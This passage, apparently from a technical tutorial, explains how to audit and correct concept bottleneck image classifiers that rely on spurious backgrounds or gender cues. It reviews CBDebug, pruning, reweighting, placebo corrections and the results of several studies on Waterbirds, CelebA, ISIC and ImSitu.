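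Rescaling might produce a gain whichever concept the owner deleted. Larger weights on the remaining concepts raise the "table" score on many images, and a model that predicts "table" more often will recognise more tables. To rule this out, the owner should repeat the procedure with an irrelevant concept.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues included a similar control in a user study. In nine tasks, they showed 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. On average, participants deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task. Their deletions raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of those ten concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

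However, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. Pruning changed accuracy on MetaShift from 86.37% to 86.39%, and in their user study, participants' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%. Their unedited models were already about as accurate on MetaShift as the original study's models were after fine-tuning, so there may have been little reliance to remove. Even so, the early result is weak evidence that pruning works in general.

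### How CBDebug turns marked concepts into new training weights

Enouen and Galhotra introduced CBDebug in September 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. The method uses a reviewer's judgement about concepts to change how the model trains on each image.

1. **Mark.** A person marks each concept as spurious or leaves it in place. The method deletes the marked concepts from the label predictor.

2. **Label.** The concept extractor computes the activations of the marked concepts on every training image. These numbers replace the background labels that most datasets lack.

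3. **Reweight.** The method makes a copy of the activations and class labels, then shuffles the class labels in the copy, so that they no longer have any connection with the activations. A classifier learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones and gives each training image a probability $p_i$ of belonging to the shuffled copy. The image's weight is

$$u_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

4. **Augment.** Images with low weights usually show the common combinations, so the method alters these most often. For a post-hoc CBM, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a marked concept, in proportions of three to one. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that activate a marked concept. The class label stays the same.

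5. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered images, using the weights. PIP-Net updates the whole network. The post-hoc CBM updates only its label predictor.

A waterbird in front of a forest is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy, so its $p_i$ is high. If $p_i$ were 0.9, the image would count nine times. With a perfect classifier, each image's weight would be the number of images with its class and background expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For Waterbirds, these ideal weights can be calculated from the image counts, and Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights for one participant in their study.

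| Combination | Training images | Ideal weight | Average weight given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weights correct only part of the imbalance. With the average weights, water appears behind about 61% of waterbirds, down from 95%, and 12% of landbirds, up from 5%. One likely reason is that the concept activations detect backgrounds imperfectly. With higher weights, the model would learn what a waterbird on land looks like mainly from 56 heavily repeated photographs. Augmentation is meant to reduce this problem by supplying more varied examples.

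### The user study on Waterbirds

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for a PIP-Net and a post-hoc CBM on both Waterbirds and MetaShift. They saw the ten image patches that best matched each PIP-Net concept and the names of the concepts the post-hoc CBM used. Enouen and Galhotra then ran every correction separately for each student's choices. Because the instructions explained shortcut learning and mentioned that the post-hoc CBM's vocabulary included some possibly spurious concepts, the study tests the correction better than it tests whether people would notice a shortcut unprompted.

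The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Treatment | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 71.9 ± 2.7 |
| Removal only | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 74.4 ± 2.2 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 1.0 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 75.5 ± 2.9 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 74.2 ± 4.8 |
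| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |

Results vary too much between sessions to rank the two best treatments for the post-hoc CBM. The standard deviation is about 16 points over six sessions, so each average is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points, and the two averages are less than 4 points apart. CBDebug's 19-point advantage over ordinary retraining is more convincing, but it still needs some caution because the six sessions started from only three trained models.

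Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and usually harmed the post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM used too few concepts, roughly 10 to 30 compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and had relied on the background instead of useful bird features. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Discover-then-Name bottleneck that Rao and colleagues tested had only ten concepts, and removing five of them improved its accuracy on both rare combinations.

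Another possible cause is that deletion upsets the balance between classes. In the invented classifier from an earlier section, webbed feet and hooked beak together contribute at most 1.7 if activations run from 0 to 1, barely more than the 1.6 that the constant subtracts. Without water, the model would classify nearly every bird as a landbird. Adding water's average contribution of 1.0 back to the constant would prevent this. An auditor should make this adjustment before concluding that removal has failed.

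*CHOQOLATE* builds a similar safeguard into the model. It combines concepts into a few groups, using nonnegative weights that sum to one within each group. When someone deletes a concept, the method also deletes all its interactions with other concepts and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. On standard bias benchmarks, the method performed about as well as methods that need group labels or retraining.

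Deleting only one of several correlated concepts can cause a different problem. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that correlated concepts compensate for each other in a linear label predictor. In the earlier example with "water" and "beach", deleting only "water" could turn beaches into evidence for a landbird, so the auditor should delete both concepts together.

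### Why ordinary retraining brings the shortcut back

After concepts are removed, the label predictor can learn new weights from the same biased photographs. In Enouen and Galhotra's example, "sea" and "water" replaced "beach", "harbor" and "lake" among the five main waterbird concepts, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds.

The replacements were available because participants saw only the concepts that the model was already using, while the full vocabulary contained many other backgrounds with zero weight. An auditor should therefore mark every suspected background concept in the vocabulary, including those with zero weight, before retraining.

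With CBDebug, the main waterbird concepts became "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". The corrected post-hoc CBMs still misclassified, on average, about half of the images in the worst group, even though every name describes a bird and a reviewer might well approve the list. Orange eyes don't define a waterbird, and the activation may not be responding to eyes at all. CBDebug can't repair a poorly grounded concept in a post-hoc CBM because it leaves the concept layer unchanged. Its results for PIP-Net were more stable, possibly in part because it can change that model's concepts.

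### Letting a language model mark the concepts

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the participants with GPT-3.5. The prompt gave the task and the concept names, and defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label because of dataset bias. GPT-3.5 classified each concept with a short justification, and marked more concepts as spurious than people did.

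The table gives worst-group accuracy for the post-hoc CBM in percent. The ISIC row gives a ranking score instead, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset | Original | Removal | Ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| MetaShift | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
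| ISIC | 39.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 58.0 |

The automated marks worked about as well as human ones on the two datasets where both are available. Backgrounds in a bird task are an easy case, though, because their names alone identify them as backgrounds. A language model given only concept names would approve "webbed feet" even if that concept's activation responds to water. It also can't determine whether a background will remain informative where the owner plans to use the classifier.

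The other two datasets show why worst-group accuracy shouldn't be the only measure. On CelebA, CBDebug raised it by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%, so the owner has to decide whether to accept the lower average. On ISIC, the original bottleneck ranked lesions worse than chance and the corrected one only slightly better, so the corrected model is still far from a usable classifier.

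### When gender information survives concept removal

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (March 2026), Tong, Salaun and colleagues tested whether deleting concepts removes gender bias from a classifier of human activities. They used 20,792 photographs of 200 activities from ImSitu. In a typical activity, about 62% of the images show people of the same gender. Their bottleneck took its concepts from GPT-3 and its activations from CLIP.

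They measured bias amplification, which is the gender information that a classifier adds beyond what the dataset already contains. They calculated it by training a model to guess the person's gender from the predicted activity alone, then subtracting the accuracy of guesses based on the true activities from that model's accuracy. Before making the second set of guesses, they randomly changed enough of the true activity labels to match the classifier's error rate.

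A language model selected the 46 concepts most associated with gender. Deleting them and retraining the bottleneck did not reduce the amplification. Setting their activations to zero at test time, without retraining, lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points. Zeroing 50 concepts chosen by a gender classifier lowered it by 0.5 points. Both deletions lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The bottleneck used 332 non-zero concept contributions to classify a photograph of someone frying food. The 307 smallest added up to about as much as the eight largest, and without them the model predicted "cooking" instead of "frying". Many of these small contributions came from concepts with no obvious connection to frying. Gender information could be spread over many concepts in the same way, in which case deleting "necktie" would hardly affect it.

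Tong and colleagues therefore tried two other corrections. Top-*k* filtering keeps only the *k* largest concept activations in each image and sets the rest to zero. In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict gender from the classifier's output, while the label predictor learns to classify activities while making gender hard to predict.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
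| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Network without concepts, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Sparse CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Sparse CBM, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-*k* filtering | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM with top-*k* filtering and adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Top-*k* filtering gave higher accuracy and slightly less amplification than the sparse CBM. Adversarial training reduced amplification more but, unlike filtering, requires gender labels. The best combination had 28% less amplification than the network without concepts and 23% less than the sparse CBM.

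In these results, adversarial training reduces the bias more than deleting the necktie concept does, but deleting the concept is a more direct test of whether the classifier relied on neckties. Adversarial training reduces gender information whatever its source, so its success would not confirm that the classifier had used neckties.

### An earlier attempt to build a bottleneck without the bias

In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) showed that leaving backgrounds out of the vocabulary isn't enough to keep background information out of the concept activations. They built bottlenecks for Waterbirds using only CUB's 112 bird attributes, then trained another classifier to predict the background from those activations. Its accuracy was 72.8% with a CLIP-based post-hoc CBM and 53.0% with a CBM trained on human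 concept labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy was only 31.6%.

Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons. CLIP may have learned to associate bird features with their usual surroundings, and graded activations can carry more hidden information than yes-or-no ones. Their experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate these explanations.

Their alternative still avoided human labelling. GPT-3 proposed concepts, and LLaVA described every training image. The method extracted keywords from the descriptions, found those that correlated strongly with a class, and deleted proposed concepts that resembled them. LLaVA then answered yes or no for each remaining concept on each image, and a new concept extractor learned from the answers. On MetaShift, the keyword search found the known shortcuts "bed", "couch", "bike" and "benches", along with "leash" and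 "frisbee".

The resulting bottleneck had a worst-group accuracy of 83.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% for one trained on human labels and 72.6% for an ordinary network. However, the automatic filter can remove real class features, because they correlate with the class too. If the descriptions had often mentioned webbed feet, the filter could have deleted that concept. It also removes the background concepts that an auditor would use to check for reliance, so an owner who builds a bottleneck this way should keep a separate copy with the full vocabulary for later audits.

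When Kim and colleagues compared LLaVA's labels with CUB's processed human labels, only 21% of LLaVA's "yes" answers matched, though some of the disagreement comes from errors in CUB's labels. Even so, a bottleneck trained on LLaVA's labels for these attributes had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. Worst-group accuracy, like average accuracy, is therefore weak evidence that the concepts have the right names.

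### When a correction fails

If worst-group accuracy doesn't rise, the original finding may still be right. The correction may have failed to remove the reliance, or it may have damaged something else. The auditor can check for several such causes.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Other activations still carry the background | Predict the background from the remaining activations |
| Deletion favoured one class | Adjust the constants and measure all four groups again |
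| Retraining found replacements | Compare the main concepts before and after |
| The new weights were too weak | Recalculate how often the concept appears in each class, using the weights |
| The model has no good alternative features | Fine-tune on varied images and see whether accuracy rises |

The most informative check is to repeat the background swaps from the section on image edits. If the corrected model's score still changes when a forest replaces a lake, the model still relies on the background, so the correction is not a test of whether that reliance caused the errors.

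If the score no longer changes and the worst group still does badly, the auditor has reason to revise the finding. The classifier may well have relied on water, as the first round of edits showed, but that reliance can't explain the remaining errors. Waterbirds on land might also be smaller in the frame or belong to species that are harder to recognise.

### When a correction succeeds

Worst-group accuracy can rise because of something other than the named concept. Retraining alone raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 33.2%, so this part of CBDebug's gain is little evidence of which training images mattered. An auditor should compare the corrected model with an ordinarily retrained one as well as with the original.

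Reweighting can also improve accuracy when the auditor has marked the wrong concept. Suppose a classifier relies on water but the auditor marks "boat". Boats mostly appear on water, so waterbirds without boats are more often on land than waterbirds with them. Giving the images without boats more weight would weaken the link between waterbirds and water, and accuracy on waterbirds on land could rise even though the classifier never used boats. The auditor can check whether boats mattered by comparing accuracy on waterbirds on open water with and without a boat. If the original model relied on boats, it should do worse without them, and the correction should narrow that gap.

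In the user study, when two students marked concepts in the same post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, their agreement averaged only 51.4%, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net. Retraining still improved the post-hoc CBM on average. Different sets of marks can apparently lead to similar repairs, so an improvement doesn't confirm that every marked concept was a shortcut.

A placebo correction makes the test stricter. The auditor selects an equal number of concepts that are about as common as the suspects but that the model has no reason to use, such as the coloured squares added as controls when assembling the vocabulary, then applies the same reweighting, augmentation and retraining. Because results varied so much between runs, both the real and placebo corrections need several random starting points. The evidence for the audit is how much more the real correction improves the model than the placebo does,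 measured on test images that nobody used to choose the concepts or tune the correction.

If the bottleneck was only a stand-in for the deployed classifier, correcting it doesn't repair that classifier. But CBDebug assigns its weights to training images, so the owner could also use them to retrain the classifier. This would test an audit of the classifier more directly, though Enouen and Galhotra tested only bottlenecks. If the retrained classifier does better on waterbirds on land, and a placebo set of weights doesn't have the same effect, the auditor has evidence about the classifier itself.
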